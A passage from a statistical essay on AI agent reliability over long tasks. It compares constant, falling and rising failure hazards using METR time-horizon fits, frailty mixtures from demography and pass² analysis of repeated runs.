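Tran-Truong and Le assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout a run. The mix of states among unfinished runs therefore eventually settles, and so does the hazard, however many states the chain has. The hazard can fall before then if runs begin in a risky state, but it can't fall indefinitely. Its eventual value depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions between working states, which is the factor by which the number of unfinished runs shrinks at each step once the mix has settled. In the two-state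 model with r at 0.2, this factor is 0.9945, which corresponds to the hazard of 0.55%.

Their simplest chain shows another way in which a constant hazard per step can look like a falling one. It has one working state, from which the run succeeds with probability μ at each step and fails with probability ε, so the chance of eventual success is μ / (μ + ε). If a task would take n steps on average without failures, μ is 1/n and the chance of success is

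1 / (1 + εn)

This is METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1, applied to steps. When ε is 1%, the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks that take 100 steps on average, 33% of those that take 200, and 20% of those that take 400. If every run needed exactly the average number of steps, the success rates would be 37%, 13% and 2%. Success declines more slowly in the chain because some runs finish early and so have fewer steps in which to fail.

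Tran-Truong and Le include two checks on whether a chain describes its data. The first compares the predicted numbers of steps to success with the recorded ones, which can reveal a drifting hazard. The second tests whether the previous step helps to predict the next one once the current step is known. They simulated 15 sets of runs in which the previous step did help. The first check detected this in none of the sets and the second detected it in all of them, so a chain can seem to predict correctly when runs succeed even if it omits the effect of earlier steps.

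The software has been tested only on synthetic runs. On seven sets generated from absorbing chains, its predicted success curves came within 5.3 percentage points of those of held-out runs. It can therefore recover a chain with fixed probabilities where one exists, but it is still unknown whether real agents behave like such a chain.

### What each mechanism predicts

Experiments could separate these mechanisms by changing one thing in a run and watching what happens afterwards.

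| Mechanism | Hazard during the task | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard decisions come first | Falls | Giving the agent a correct plan removes most of the early risk |
| The agent learns the environment | Falls | A replacement agent without the notes starts at a higher hazard |
| Checking and repair improve | Falls | The agent repairs the same kind of error faster late in the task than early |
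| Errors persist | Rises | Planting an error makes later errors more common, and removing it reverses the effect |
| The state grows | Rises | Errors become more common in long runs that have been clean so far, and a shorter context helps |
| Steps depend on more earlier work | Rises | At the same point in a run, steps with more dependencies fail more often |
| Recovery at a fixed rate | Rises briefly, then constant | The chance of repairing a given kind of error is the same early and late |

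Even with a constant hazard, fatal errors in failed runs cluster towards the start, because fewer runs survive to fail later. If the agent succeeds on 50% of its attempts at a task, the median fatal error comes 42% of the way through. If it succeeds on 5%, the median comes at 22%. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. A constant hazard could produce that figure at a success rate of about 2.5%. They examined only failed runs, so their figure can't show whether the hazard fell.

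Zhao adds that researchers could measure self-conditioning and recovery separately by planting errors in the shortened tasks proposed for testing the prefix assumption. The shortened tasks would also test whether the hazard appears to rise because a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. If so, an agent could fail disproportionately often on long tasks without becoming more likely to fail as it advanced through one of them.

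## What fitted success curves show

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's already published data, one for each language model and one for the people METR had timed, and the results changed Ord's mind. Each fit finds the scale s and shape κ that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. The exponential is the Weibull curve with κ = 1, so the fitted κ measures how far an agent's success departs from a constant hazard, and in which direction.

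### The fitted shapes

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for people. Zhao gives the estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, while Ord describes the models as clustered around 0.6. Differences within that range greatly change the time horizon at high reliability. T99 is about 1/110 of T50 if κ is 0.9 and about 1/1,160 if κ is 0.6.

More capable models had a larger s, but their values of κ were not systematically higher or lower. A larger s stretches the whole curve along the time axis, so doubling s doubles T50, T80 and every other horizon. With κ at 0.6, doubling s also divides the hazard at any given point in a task by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, which cuts it by about a third. Under a constant hazard, doubling the horizons would require cutting the hazard by half.

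Ord changed his view because every model's κ was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. He now expects agents to succeed more often than the exponential predicts on tasks longer than T50, and less often on shorter ones. He did not count the better fit itself as evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it generalizes.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models' successes on the original suite had an average correlation of about 0.73, and that an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. If the suite includes several long tasks that suit language models, every κ will be too low. Hamilton's confidence intervals came from resampling individual runs, and resampling tasks gave similar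 results. METR also resamples whole families of related tasks, which allows for the chance that a family is unrepresentative.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a κ below 1, so such a value may not describe the agents.

### Weibull or log-logistic

Hamilton also fitted METR's log-logistic curve and compared it with the Weibull using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC scores a curve by how probable it makes the data, with a penalty for each parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the one that makes the data more probable scores better. The Weibull scored better for seven language models and the log-logistic for seven. A hierarchical model, which estimates all the language models together, slightly favoured the log-logistic.

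The log-logistic can also be justified without reference to hazards. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post written in reply to Ord's first essay, starts from a standard model of contests such as chess. Each player has a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If the agent's strength is its T50 and the task's strength is its human time, the agent's odds of success are T50/t, which is METR's curve with β = 1. For other values of β, the odds are this ratio raised to the power β. According to the post, this model explains the data about as well as a constant hazard does. It treats a longer task as a stronger opponent and includes no change in the agent during the task, but the hazard calculated from the curve still falls.

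Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent when only its T50 is known. The curves' shapes are typical of the fits to METR's data.

| Curve | T80/T50 | T99/T50 | T99 if T50 is 5 hours | Success at four times T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.32 | 1/69 | 4 min 20 s | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 16 s | 20% |
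| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 0.18 | 1/312 | 58 s | 25% |

The Weibull and the log-logistic almost agree at 80%, and at four times T50 one predicts 20% success and the other 25%. Detecting that difference takes far more long tasks than METR has. For an agent with a T50 of two hours, four times T50 is eight hours, and TH1.1 has 31 tasks of that length or more. If the agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, its measured success rate on those 31 has a standard error of about eight percentage points. A measurement that imprecise could cast doubt on the exponential's prediction of 6%, but it could not distinguish the Weibull from the log-logistic. For a stronger agent, the suite has no tasks long enough. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, has a T50 of about 12 hours, so four times its T50 is 48 hours, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

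The two curves separate quickly on very short tasks, where the chance of failure is about (t/s)^κ on the Weibull curve and (t/T50)^β on the log-logistic. They are equally steep at T50 when β is about 1.39 times κ, so curves that agree near T50 have different exponents on very short tasks. In the table's examples, each additional nine of reliability divides the Weibull horizon by about 46, the log-logistic horizon by about 18, and the exponential horizon by 10.

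Ord puts the Weibull T99 at 1/20 of the log-logistic T99, but in the table it is a little over a quarter. The size of the gap depends on which two fits one compares. With a κ of 0.6 and the same T50, the log-logistic would need a β of about 1.13 to give a ratio of 1/20. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### The missing test of the exponential

Ord asked in 2025 for a formal comparison of the exponential with METR's curve. A confidence interval for κ that excludes 1 is one such test, since it rejects the exponential within the Weibull family. It does not measure how well each curve predicts results on tasks left out of the fit, and no one seems to have made that comparison yet.

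The broadest comparison of curves is Alexander Barry's research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which tests eleven alternatives to the standard logistic fit. They include the Weibull but not the exponential, along with a logistic curve capped at a 99.5% success rate and several methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average. Barry scored the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The Weibull did about as well as the standard logistic fit, which agrees with Hamilton's even split.

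*How Fast Do Agents Rot? (2026)* compares a constant hazard with other curves on controlled tasks of varying length, using the Akaike information criterion, a score similar to the BIC. A geometric curve, on which each further step multiplies success by the same factor, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold pattern, in which strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then dropped sharply.

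The geometric curve was compared with a threshold and a straight line, neither of which has a falling hazard. On the straight line, the same share of all runs fails at each step, so the hazard rises as fewer runs survive. On the threshold, the hazard jumps. The 28 cases where the geometric curve fit better are therefore evidence against a hazard that rises in these ways, but they don't test a Weibull curve with κ below 1, whose hazard falls. The tasks also favour a constant hazard. In one family, called Cipher, a single misapplied edit invalidates every later step, so the agent cannot recover.

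An easy, direct test on METR's data would be to fit a Weibull curve with a single κ for all models, fit another with κ fixed at 1, and compare their predictions for families left out of both fits.

### How much the shape depends on the fit

The ratio of T80 to T50 indicates the curve's shape. A constant hazard makes T80 about a third of T50. For the log-logistic, the ratio is 4^(−1/β), and Zhao points out that β is therefore at most 1 only if T80 is at most a quarter of T50. Kwa and colleagues report that T80 was between a sixth and a quarter of T50 for the models in their study, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1.

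The next table gives some pairs. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes; AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, rounds the first to 4 hours 50 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Barry directly states only the T50 of the standard fit. The other values were calculated from the rounded percentage changes in his note, so they are approximate.

| Model and fit | T50 | T80 | T80/T50 | Implied shape |
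|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite, log-logistic | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | β = 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite, log-logistic | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | β = 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1, log-logistic | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | β = 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1, Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 0.10 | κ = 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1, log-logistic with shared slope | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.19 | β = 0.84 |

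All five ratios are below 0.32, the value for a constant hazard. But the last three rows describe the same model on the same tasks, and the ratio nearly doubles when the fit uses one slope for all models. Barry found that this shared-slope version predicted omitted families better than any of his other methods, on both of his measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures, and the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of them. Much of the apparent difference in shape between models seems to be noise.

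Failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the slope because the logistic fit penalizes a failure more when the predicted chance of success was higher. The penalty is logarithmic, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds three times as much to it as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 90%. Occasional failures on trivial tasks therefore make the fitted curve flatter, with a lower T80 and a higher T50.

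To measure this effect, Barry changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, while T80 almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio of T80 to T50 rose from about 0.10 to at least 0.22, which corresponds to a β of 0.9 or more. Much of the evidence for a flat curve, and so for a falling hazard, therefore comes from failures on these short tasks. If those failures have causes unrelated to length, such as a misread question or a faulty tool, they are weak evidence about the hazard in the tenth hour of a task.

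In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on large values of β that had also flattened the curves. The penalty had raised T50 for strong models and generally lowered T80. Removing it reduced recent models' T50 by up to 20%.

This may explain part of what puzzled Ord about Claude Opus 4.5. The model had a long T50 but an unremarkable T80, so Ord expected its κ to be closer to the human value than other models' were. But Hamilton's estimate gave it a κ like that of the other models and a scale like that of people. Ord suspected noise. METR's penalty had widened the gap between the two horizons, while Hamilton had fitted his curves separately. METR's T50 estimate for the model on the original suite was also very uncertain, with the upper end of the interval at 4.4 times the estimate. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 has almost the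 same ratio of T50 to T80 in the corrected fit.

### Errors in human times

Errors in the measured task lengths also flatten the curve. Agents will pass more "eight-hour" tasks if some of them really take two hours, and fewer "30-minute" tasks if some of those really take two hours. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimated lengths are within a factor of four.

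If every task length had an error as large as METR's estimated lengths do, an agent with a constant hazard would seem to have a falling one, because its exponential success curve would look roughly like a Weibull curve with κ = 0.75. Tasks with several timed attempts have smaller errors, so errors in task length probably can't bring κ down from 1 to 0.6 by themselves, but they could account for a good part of the difference.

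Barry tried to remove the effect with simulation-extrapolation. He added random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed as the errors grew, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. For Opus 4.6, the adjusted Weibull fit has a T50 of 6 hours 49 minutes and a T80 of 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of T50 to T80 corresponds to a κ of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 before the adjustment. Barry warns that the extrapolation is very uncertain. In simulations where he added as much error as the data probably already contain, T50 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

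### Where smooth curves miss the data

Unlike the three curves in the first table, the success rates do not decline smoothly. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed close to 60% of the tasks in the original suite that took people one to two hours, and none that took two to four hours. METR's fitted T50 of 59 minutes is a compromise between these results, and the curve lies below the 95% confidence intervals for both the half-hour-to-one-hour and one-to-two-hour groups.

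Nguyen and Fithian found that all 26 models in their study departed from the curve in the same way, whereas a single model's departure could be due to chance. They replaced the straight line in METR's regression with a spline, a flexible curve, shared by all the models. This improved predictions for tasks left out of the fit. In the spline, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time on either side of that range. Going from a T50 of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

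The hazard of such a curve drops almost to zero at around two minutes and stays there until 30 minutes, because success hardly declines over that range. It then jumps up and starts to fall again. No Weibull or log-logistic curve can have this shape. One possible cause of the plateau in success is the overhead in human times, which is large for tasks of this length. A κ fitted across the whole suite averages over the plateau, so it may not describe the hazard at any particular task length.

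### The human success curve

As tasks get longer, people's success rate falls more slowly than agents'. On the original suite, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the tasks of a few seconds, but in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. From the human curve of Kwa and colleagues, Ord read success rates of about 50% at 1.5 hours and more than 20% at 12 hours. These rates imply a Weibull κ of at most 0.4, close to Hamilton's 0.37.

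If an agent with a κ of 0.6 had the same T50 as people, it would do better than them on short tasks and worse on long ones. On tasks an eighth as long as T50, the agent would succeed 82% of the time and people 73%. On tasks eight times as long as T50, the rates would be 9% and 22%. Ord takes this as a sign that an important difference between people and agents remains, but whether that is right depends partly on how the human curve was produced.

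The human curve pools people of different ability, as Ord noted in 2025, whereas each agent has its own curve. Suppose every person has a constant hazard, but half of them have a half-life of 24 minutes and the other half have one of 10 hours. Their combined success rate is 49% at 1.5 hours and 22% at 12 hours, which is roughly what Ord read from the plot. By 12 hours the less able half have almost all failed, so the remaining successes come from the other half. This example needs a 25-fold difference in half-life, which seems large for professionals recruited to similar standards. However, different people also attempted different tasks, and a person's half-life could vary with the subject.

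The shape of the curve also depends on when people give up. Suppose 40% of people soon abandon any task longer than an hour, while the rest have a constant hazard and a half-life of 10 hours. The overall success rate is then 54% at 1.5 hours and 26% at 12 hours. The curve is flat because most failures happen at the start, whatever the length of the task. If people instead gave up at a steady rate per hour, this would only add to a constant hazard, and success would still decline exponentially.

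The selection of tasks could flatten the human curve further. METR can calculate a human time from attempts only if at least one person succeeded. With four attempts at each task, a curve limited to tasks timed this way could never fall below 25%. METR estimates the length of tasks that nobody completed, so the bias depends on how many of these tasks the human curve includes. The bias would be greatest among the longest tasks, where failures are most common.

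For these reasons, the difference between 0.37 and 0.6 doesn't yet show that an individual person's hazard falls faster than an agent's. A fairer comparison would follow the same person through many tasks, or pool several agents' results as METR pools people's.

The shape of the human curve also matters for direct comparisons between agents and people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon based on METR's human success rates instead of a fixed 50%, and finds that it has been growing much more steeply than METR's. One can calculate such a horizon as the task length at which an agent's curve crosses the human one. Suppose people have a T50 of 1.5 hours and a β of 0.5, and an agent has a T50 of three hours and a β of 0.8. The curves cross at about 9.5 hours. If the agent has the same T50 but a β of 0.6, they cross at about 96 hours. If its β equals the human value,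 the curves never cross and the agent's horizon is infinite.

Whether agents' slopes are approaching the human slope therefore matters for this measure. In a discussion under the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant reports a noisy trend toward it. The trend was already statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but became significant across all companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. The same participant advises against extrapolating the slope by itself. The success of the shared-slope fits is another reason for caution, since a sizable real trend should have made separate slopes predict better.

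## Why a mixture of easy and hard tasks looks like a falling hazard

Hamilton's fits across different tasks support the claim that agents' success declines more slowly than an exponential as tasks get longer. If some tasks are much harder for an agent than others that take humans the same time, success will decline this way even if the agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. The fits alone therefore don't establish Ord's conclusion that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

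### Two kinds of task

Take an agent that faces two kinds of task, in equal numbers at every length. On the hard kind it has a constant hazard of 2% per minute of human time, and on the easy kind 0.2%. Its success rate on all tasks of length t is the average of two exponentials:

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.02t) + ½ exp(−0.002t)

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Hard tasks' share of successes | Hazard of the pooled curve, per minute |
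|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.10% |
| 30 min | 55% | 94% | 75% | 37% | 0.86% |
| 60 min | 30% | 89% | 59% | 25% | 0.66% |
| 120 min | 9% | 79% | 44% | 10% | 0.39% |
| 240 min | 1% | 62% | 31% | 1% | 0.22% |

The pooled hazard falls by four fifths, although no task has a falling hazard. It is the average of the hard tasks' 2% hazard and the easy tasks' 0.2% hazard, weighted by each kind's share of the agent's successes. On very short tasks the agent succeeds at both kinds, so the two hazards count equally. By four hours almost all of its successes are on easy tasks, so the pooled hazard is only slightly above 0.2%.

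For any mixture of constant hazards, the slope of the pooled hazard is

h′(t) = −Var(λ)

where the variance is taken over the tasks' hazards λ, each weighted by the agent's chance of passing that task at length t. A variance can't be negative, so the pooled hazard never rises, and it falls for as long as the tasks differ.

The invented agent has a T50 of about 90 minutes and a T80 of about 22, a ratio of 0.245. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of about 0.81, within the range Hamilton found for the leading models. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and a much wider spread of difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave a κ of 0.53.

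If the agent is two hours into a task of unknown kind and has not failed, its chance of getting through the next hour is 83%, compared with 59% for the first hour. The chance is higher because a task the agent has worked on for two hours without failing is probably an easy one. The agent's risk of failing on that task has not changed, though an observer could easily conclude that the agent has settled into its work.

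### The same effect in demography

Demographers have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, and concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. Frail people tend to die first, so each older age group contains a larger share of robust people, and the population's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk of dying.

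*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives an example similar to the one above. Four fifths of a group have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have one of 0.01, so the pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01. The paper applies this to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The rate may decline because each prisoner becomes less likely to reoffend, or because some are "incorrigible" and others "reformed", each with a constant hazard, and the incorrigible return to prison early.

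In another of their examples, the hazards of both groups rise throughout. The pooled hazard rises at first, drops when most of the frailer group has died, and then rises again. When individual hazards change, the slope of the pooled hazard is the average slope of the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards. If the variance is larger than the average slope, the pooled hazard falls even while every individual's hazard is rising.

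Ord raised this possibility in the footnote to his 2025 essay, noting that some tasks may be "inherently easier than others per unit time". He did not return to it in February 2026, when he accepted that the hazard falls.

### What a success curve leaves open

Zhao made the objection exact. For a log-logistic curve with β at most 1,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β) = ∫ exp(−λt) μ(dλ)

where μ is a distribution of hazards over tasks. In words, some collection of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, produces exactly that curve. The same holds for every Weibull curve with κ at most 1.

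When β is 1, the hazards across tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/T50. For an agent with a T50 of one hour, the average hazard is 1.7% per minute. A tenth of the tasks have a hazard below 0.18% per minute, and a tenth have one above 3.8%.

The proof uses the fact that the successive derivatives of exp(−λt) alternate in sign without end, since the curve falls, its fall slows, the slowing weakens, and so on. Any average of such curves has the same property. A classical theorem by Bernstein gives the converse, that any curve on positive t with this property is an average of exponentials if it starts at 1. Zhao then only has to show that log-logistic and Weibull curves have the property when their exponents are at most 1. When β is above 1, the log-logistic hazard rises at first, which no mixture of constant hazards can do.

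To cover hazards that change during a task, Zhao gives each task a difficulty factor Z, its frailty, and writes the agent's chance of passing it as

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

Here k is the within-task shape, below 1 for a falling hazard and above 1 for a rising one. Zhao proves that this model can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k ≥ β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ if and only if k ≥ κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a k of 0.6, in which case all tasks of the same length are equally hard and the hazard falls during each one. It is equally compatible with a k of 1 (a constant hazard) or 2 (a rising one), if tasks of the same length vary enough in difficulty.

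k has a lower limit because averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can't steepen a curve. If k is 0.5, making a task a hundredth as long divides its accumulated hazard by ten for a given Z. The chance of failure therefore drops by a factor of at most ten, and so does the average chance over all tasks. But on a log-logistic curve with β = 1, making an already very short task a hundredth as long cuts the chance of failure by a factor of almost 100, so no mixture of tasks with a k of 0.5 can produce that curve. k has no upper limit, because a wider spread of difficulty can always flatten a steeper within-task curve.

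This also weakens Ord's original argument for a constant hazard. An exponential success curve is a Weibull curve with κ = 1, and a mixture of tasks whose hazards rise in proportion to the agent's progress (k = 2) can produce it exactly. So even a perfect exponential fit to METR's data would not have shown that the hazard was constant within tasks.

In Zhao's model, the direction of the hazard can be inferred only if β or κ is above 1, because k must then also be above 1, which means the hazard rises. On METR's original suite, Zhao's estimates of β exceed 1 for 15 of 32 models, including OpenAI's o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). On TH1.1, only one of 20 models has an estimate above 1, and the values for o3 and GPT-5 are about 0.90 and 0.79. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for these slopes. Because the estimates for o3 and GPT-5 are above 1 on one set of tasks and below 1 on another that overlaps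 it, their curves are poor evidence of a rising hazard.

### What the proof assumes

The lower limit on k depends mainly on the assumption that Z is independent of task length. This means that four-hour tasks include the same proportions of hard and easy tasks as four-minute tasks do, where "hard" means hard for their length.

Without this assumption, even the lower limit no longer holds. If every task had a k of 0.5 but Z grew with the square root of task length, the accumulated hazard would be proportional to √t × √t, or t, and success would decline exponentially. An analyst would find a κ of 1 even though the hazard fell during every task. The effect is similar if long projects start with harder decisions than short ones.

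The apparent spread is probably wider among long tasks than among short ones. Errors in human time affect the curve in the same way as differences in difficulty, and they are probably larger for long tasks, because METR only estimated most of their lengths.

Interpreting k as a description of what happens during a task also requires the prefix assumption. Without it, k describes only how difficulty grows with length among tasks with the same Z.

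The mixtures are somewhat extreme. Tasks with a k above β can produce a log-logistic curve only if Z has an infinite mean, which requires a long tail of tasks that the agent would almost certainly fail even if they were very short. No real suite has such a tail, but METR's shortest tasks take people a second or more, and a long finite tail could produce nearly the same curve over the suite's range of lengths.

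### How unequal METR's tasks are

The objection matters in practice only if tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty. For constant hazards to produce a κ of 0.6, the natural logarithm of the tasks' hazards must have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a hazard one standard deviation from the median differs from it by a factor of 5.5. Errors in the human times would account for part of this spread. If those errors were as large as Barry's estimate for METR's estimated task lengths, differences in difficulty would still have to account for a factor of nearly four.

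Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the spread with an item-response model, a method from educational testing that scores students and exam questions together. The model gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty combines a part that rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and a random part, so two one-hour tasks can differ. The random part is equivalent to multiplying the task's length, so a ten-minute task that is as hard as a typical 50-minute task has a multiplier of five. Moss reports that a sizable proportion of tasks have multipliers as large as 22. If the logarithms of the multipliers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7, only about 3.5% of tasks would have multipliers above 22, so the spread in Moss's model is probably at least as wide as constant hazards require.

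Moss distinguishes an agent's typical 80% horizon, the length at which it passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, from its marginal 80% horizon, the length at which it passes 80% of tasks drawn at random. Suppose, for simplicity, that a third of tasks are five times as hard as average, a third are five times as easy, and the rest are average, and that the agent's odds of success fall in proportion to difficulty. If it passes average tasks 80% of the time, it passes the easy ones 95% of the time and the hard ones 44%, for an overall rate of 73%. It needs shorter tasks to reach 80% overall, so its marginal horizon is shorter than its typical one. If it instead passes average tasks 50% of the time, it passes the easy ones 83% of the time and the hard ones 17%, so its overall rate is also 50%.

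In Moss's fit, the typical and marginal 80% horizons differ by roughly an order of magnitude or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon is about 21 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure is 15 minutes. If Moss's T50 is close to METR's 59 minutes (the two definitions agree at 50%), T80 on tasks of average difficulty is about 0.36 of T50, slightly above the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard. This model's success curve therefore shows no sign of a falling hazard once the differences between tasks are removed.

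The marginal figures are less certain. Moss had claimed that METR's horizons were typical horizons and so overstated capability at 80% success by about a factor of ten. METR researchers replied that their fit includes all runs on both easy and hard tasks of a given length, and so comes closer to a marginal horizon. Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure the typical horizon.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent leading agents were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were a tenth of METR's. He thought the results differed because Moss included tasks with estimated human times when calculating the spread, so some of the spread would be error in the task lengths. That matters a great deal for what an agent can do in 80% of cases, but not for whether a mixture could lower κ, because real differences in difficulty and errors in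 length both flatten the curve.

Nguyen and Fithian use a more flexible item-response model. A task's difficulty for an agent is the sum of a smooth function of its human time, a random effect shared by its family of similar tasks, and a random effect specific to the task. The spread of each random effect can vary with task length, so the model does not require Moss's single spread or Zhao's assumption of independence. The smooth function plateaus between 2 and 30 minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian judge that human time predicts difficulty well over the suite as a whole.

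On the plateau, success depends mostly on which tasks METR happened to include. METR's 30-minute tasks are probably a different kind of work from its two-minute tasks, but about as hard for a language model. The prefix assumption therefore looks doubtful there, since it would treat the longer tasks as the same work continued with almost no further risk of failure.

### Different levels of the same data

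In *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), a preprint that Zhao discusses, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the rival models of agent failure describe different levels of the same data. These models are the constant hazard, accounts in which accuracy falls from step to step, and METR's log-logistic curve. He argues that the trend in T50 barely depends on which model is right, but that every forecast at high reliability does. He recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish the distribution of success rates across tasks.

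All three models can be true of one agent. If its risk of failing at each step is proportional to the number of steps it has taken, and that number is proportional to the square root of human time, its accumulated risk is proportional to human time. The hazard per minute is then constant within each task. If these constant hazards vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution, the success curve is log-logistic with β = 1. The agent's hazard would then rise when measured per step, stay constant when measured in human time within one task, and fall in METR's curve, which combines tasks.

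Hamilton's conclusion therefore still holds as a description of the curve, whatever makes the curve decline more slowly than an exponential. Comparisons of T50 between agents don't depend on the cause either. Nguyen and Fithian plotted agents' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, and after rescaling, the values almost matched METR's horizons.

The stability of κ between generations of models does not favour either explanation. A mixture of easy and hard tasks keeps its shape if a better model halves the hazard on every task. A curve whose hazard falls within each task also keeps its shape if every generation has the same k.

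The curve is much less useful for predicting success on a particular task. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent's success rate on two-hour tasks is 44%, which is the right forecast for someone who knows only the task's length. Someone who can tell that the task is hard should expect 9%, and should expect doubling its length to square that probability, as under a constant hazard. A fitted κ also may not carry over to another set of tasks. If an evaluator removed the easy half of the tasks, κ would rise from about 0.8 to exactly 1, even though the agent had not changed.

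## What repeated runs of the same task show

METR runs an agent on each task several times, six by its own account, though Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports around eight. The success curve uses only the average result, but how often the runs agree also matters. An agent that averages 50% success on two-hour tasks might have an even chance on every one, or it might pass the same half every time and always fail the rest. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

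The invented agent with easy and hard tasks lies between these extremes. On 240-minute tasks, it passes 62% of runs when the task is easy and 1% when it is hard, or 31% overall. Two runs of an easy task both succeed with probability 0.62², or 38%, and two runs of a hard task almost never do. The agent's pass² rate, the chance that two runs of a randomly chosen task both succeed, is therefore about 19%. If the agent had the same 31% chance of success on every 240-minute task, the rate would be about 10%.

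A pass² rate above the square of the success rate shows that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Determining whether the hazard rises or falls requires comparing the pass² rate with the agent's success on longer tasks.

### The pass² curve is a shifted success curve

| Human time | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Two runs, if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 75% | 59% | 56% |
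| 60 min | 59% | 44% | 35% |
| 120 min | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| 240 min | 31% | 19% | 10% |
| 480 min | 19% | 7% | 4% |

In the invented example, the chance that two runs of a 240-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 480-minute task succeeds, and the same holds for any other length and its double. The hazard is constant within each task, so two 240-minute runs carry the same total risk as one 480-minute run on a task of the same kind. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true of the average over them.

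Zhao generalizes this to hazards that change during a task. If a task has difficulty factor Z and within-task shape k, one run succeeds with probability p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of passing one task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, averaging over tasks gives

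pass²(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

On a log₂ time axis, where every doubling of task length covers the same distance, the pass² curve is therefore the success curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the shift is one doubling, so succeeding on both runs is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If k is 2, the hazard rises and the shift is half a doubling, so the equivalent task is 1.41 times as long. If k is 0.5, the hazard falls and the shift is two doublings, so the equivalent task is four times as long.

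If the hazard falls during a task, two runs must both get through the risky opening, whereas a single run of a longer task has only one such opening and adds its extra length where the hazard is low. Suppose all the invented agent's tasks were alike and its hazard fell during each one, giving the same success curve as before but a different pass² curve. Two runs of a 240-minute task would then both succeed 10% of the time. The success rate for single runs would not drop to 10% until tasks were about 810 minutes long, which is 1.8 doublings longer.

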